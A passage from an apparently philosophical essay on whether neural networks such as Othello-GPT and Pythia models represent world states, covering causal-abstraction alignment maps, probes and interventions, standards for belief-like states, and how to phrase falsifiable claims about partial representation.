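4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
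5. The network solves the task.

The proof works by hiding a look-up table in the alignment map. By the second assumption, each sentence produces a distinct pattern of activations. The map can therefore give each pattern a code number and write that number into each of its new variables. Any one of these variables is then enough to look up the value of any variable in the algorithm, because the number identifies the whole sentence.

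Now suppose we copy one variable from another sentence, so that it has the code for the second sentence while the others still have the code for the first. This combination never occurs naturally, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations that make the network answer "Kristi", which exist by the third assumption. We never run out, because there are only countably many such combinations but uncountably many suitable sets of activations. The network now gives the right answer after every swap, but only because we put the answers into the map.

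This is Newman's problem again, and the proof also resembles Chalmers's use of a clock and a dial to repair Putnam's argument. The new result is that such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible nonlinear map, they could align the algorithm perfectly with models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. The experiments therefore go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The 410-million-parameter model only began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it with the algorithm with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

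The theorem doesn't apply if the map has to be linear, because a linear map can't write a code for the whole sentence into every variable or send each new combination wherever we choose. In the experiments, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had finished training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. But avoiding the theorem this way doesn't show that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

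A linear map may miss information that the network really uses, while with an unrestricted one we may find whatever we are looking for. One safeguard is to use the untrained models as a control. A map that does equally well on trained and untrained networks gives no evidence about what training produced. Another is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested a map on different sets of names, its accuracy on the new names was low, just as a list of separate connections fails at a temperature that isn't on it.

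The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem, even though they used a nonlinear probe. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's, whereas Li and colleagues trained their probes only to read the board. The probes' training therefore included no information about which moves the network should predict after an edit. If the probes were just look-up tables, the edits' success on impossible boards would be a remarkable coincidence. The later discovery that linear probes also work makes such a coincidence even less likely.

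### What the later layers use

An edit to one tile shows that the network uses that tile, but Othello also depends on relations between tiles. To find out which tiles matter to a predicted move, Li and colleagues edited each tile in turn and measured how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the tiles that mattered most were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other tiles mattered too, which makes sense because experts choose moves for strategic reasons.

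So the effect of a tile depends on where it is in relation to others. But this doesn't show that the network uses anything like a map. An eight-by-eight board has only 38 rows, columns and diagonals with at least three tiles, and a network could learn a separate rule for each. The missing C5 opening doesn't exclude this possibility, because games with other openings use the same lines.

Li and colleagues also looked for spatial structure in the probes. They plotted the weights of each tile's probe as a point and joined the points for neighbouring tiles. The result looked somewhat like the grid of the board, but the probes for the untrained network gave a jumbled version of the grid too. Even a perfect grid in the trained network would only be available structure. To show that later layers use it, we would need a distortion test like the one proposed for rats in a maze.

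The philosopher Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that a correspondence between a language model's states and things in the world could be enough for representation if the model exploited it in a way that explained its success at some task. But a language model takes in and produces only text, so its tasks may not seem to concern anything else.

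Othello-GPT partly avoids this difficulty. Whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board, and the list of moves determines that state. We can therefore say that the network represents an abstract board without claiming that it represents any wooden discs. A language model whose activations mirror the layout of cities is a harder case. Suppose that most books put a certain town on the wrong side of a river. A model trained on them may acquire a state that matches the books but not the town's actual location. That state is accurate if the model's task is to predict what people write, but wrong if its task is to answer travellers' questions. To decide which, we have to say what counts as success, and the model may well have been trained for both tasks.

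*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the Othello study to several more language models and reports that they also learn the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one network, though a model could learn the layout without using it.

### Dependence on the list of moves

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is partly independent of the latest input. If the latest move leaves a far corner of the board untouched, the network still needs information about which discs are there. But this is less like the walker at the kitchen table than it seems, because the network still has access to the whole list of moves so far. It can recompute the board after every move instead of storing it.

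The edits give some evidence that the board's independence of the list is low. When Li and colleagues changed a tile in one layer, the next layer tended to change it back to match the original list, because it also drew on unedited activations from earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers before the change lasted. In this respect the network resembles the thermostat that weighs its sensor's reading against a stored prediction.

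Although no list of moves could have produced the impossible boards, they don't show a high degree of independence, because the researchers imposed those states, just as a neuroscientist can make AN2 fire with an electrode. To test for useful independence, we could stop the later layers from reading earlier moves and see whether the network still kept track of the board. If it did, we would have to revise the claim upwards.

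### Standards for belief

A belief is a more demanding thing to find in a network than the state of a tile. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for saying that a language model has something like beliefs. They are looking for a way in which the model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to output:

- **Accuracy:** the marks should generally be right.
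- **Coherence:** they should fit together logically.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of mark should work across different subjects.
- **Use:** the marks should help to determine what the model outputs.

A model can meet all of these standards in part. Suppose that a probe gives "Lima is in Peru" a probability of 0.9 and "Lima is not in Peru" a probability of 0.3. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2, so the marks are only roughly coherent. If the probe is right about 95 per cent of sentences on geography and 60 per cent of those on chemistry, the marks are accurate about one subject but not uniform. (These figures are also invented.)

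Herrmann and Levinstein say that the standards "come in degrees" and that the better a state meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. This commits them to graded features but not to graded status. They also want the state to be useful to us, so a state that functioned as a belief but that nobody could interpret wouldn't fully qualify. This requirement is reasonable if the aim is to detect deception, but it means that a better probe could improve a state's standing without any change in the model.

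An average score would hide the most important differences between states. One state might have high accuracy, coherence and uniformity but no effect on the output, in which case it is just something a probe can read. Another that strongly affects the output but has low accuracy may be a systematic error, which we would want to know about.

### Wording a claim that could be false

Someone might object that the claim "the network partly represents the board" can never be refuted. If a probe reads the tiles badly, the claim's defenders can say the network represents the board a little. If the edits fail, they can say it represents the board but doesn't use it much. Almost any result fits some degree of representation, so the claim seems empty.

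This is a good objection to the bare word "partly". The answer is to make a separate claim for each dimension and to state in advance what would count against it:

| Dimension | Claim about Othello-GPT | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe reads the tiles far better than it does from an untrained network | Similar error rates for both networks |
| Use | If we edit a tile, the predicted moves change to suit the new board | The predictions stay the same, or change in ways that don't fit the board |
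| Relations | A tile's effect on a move depends on the other tiles in line with it | The tile has the same effect whatever the rest of the line contains |
| Independence | The state of the board depends heavily on the list of moves | The network keeps track of the board without access to earlier moves |

The last claim, that independence is *low*, could be false because the network did better than expected. A partial claim can therefore underestimate a network as well as overestimate it. The claim about relations also leaves out a map-like layout, because the evidence so far doesn't support one.

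A claim also needs a minimum size. No experiment can rule out an effect that occurs once in a billion positions, so "editing a tile has some effect" is too weak to test. But suppose we claim that an edit changes the predictions correctly in at least 1 per cent of positions. If it never does so in 1,000 positions chosen at random, the claim is almost certainly false, because the probability of such a result would be at most

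0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

Defenders of the claim could still retreat to 0.1 per cent. They would then have given up most of their original prediction, and readers could tell how much from the new figure.

We could claim that the activations of Othello-GPT, once it has been trained on random games, carry the state of nearly every tile, and that its later layers use those states and some relations between them to predict legal moves. We would add that the states depend heavily on the list of moves, and that nobody has shown that the network uses a spatial layout. This full claim is easier to disagree with than "the network has a world model", because a critic can accept the part about tiles and design an experiment to challenge the part about relations.
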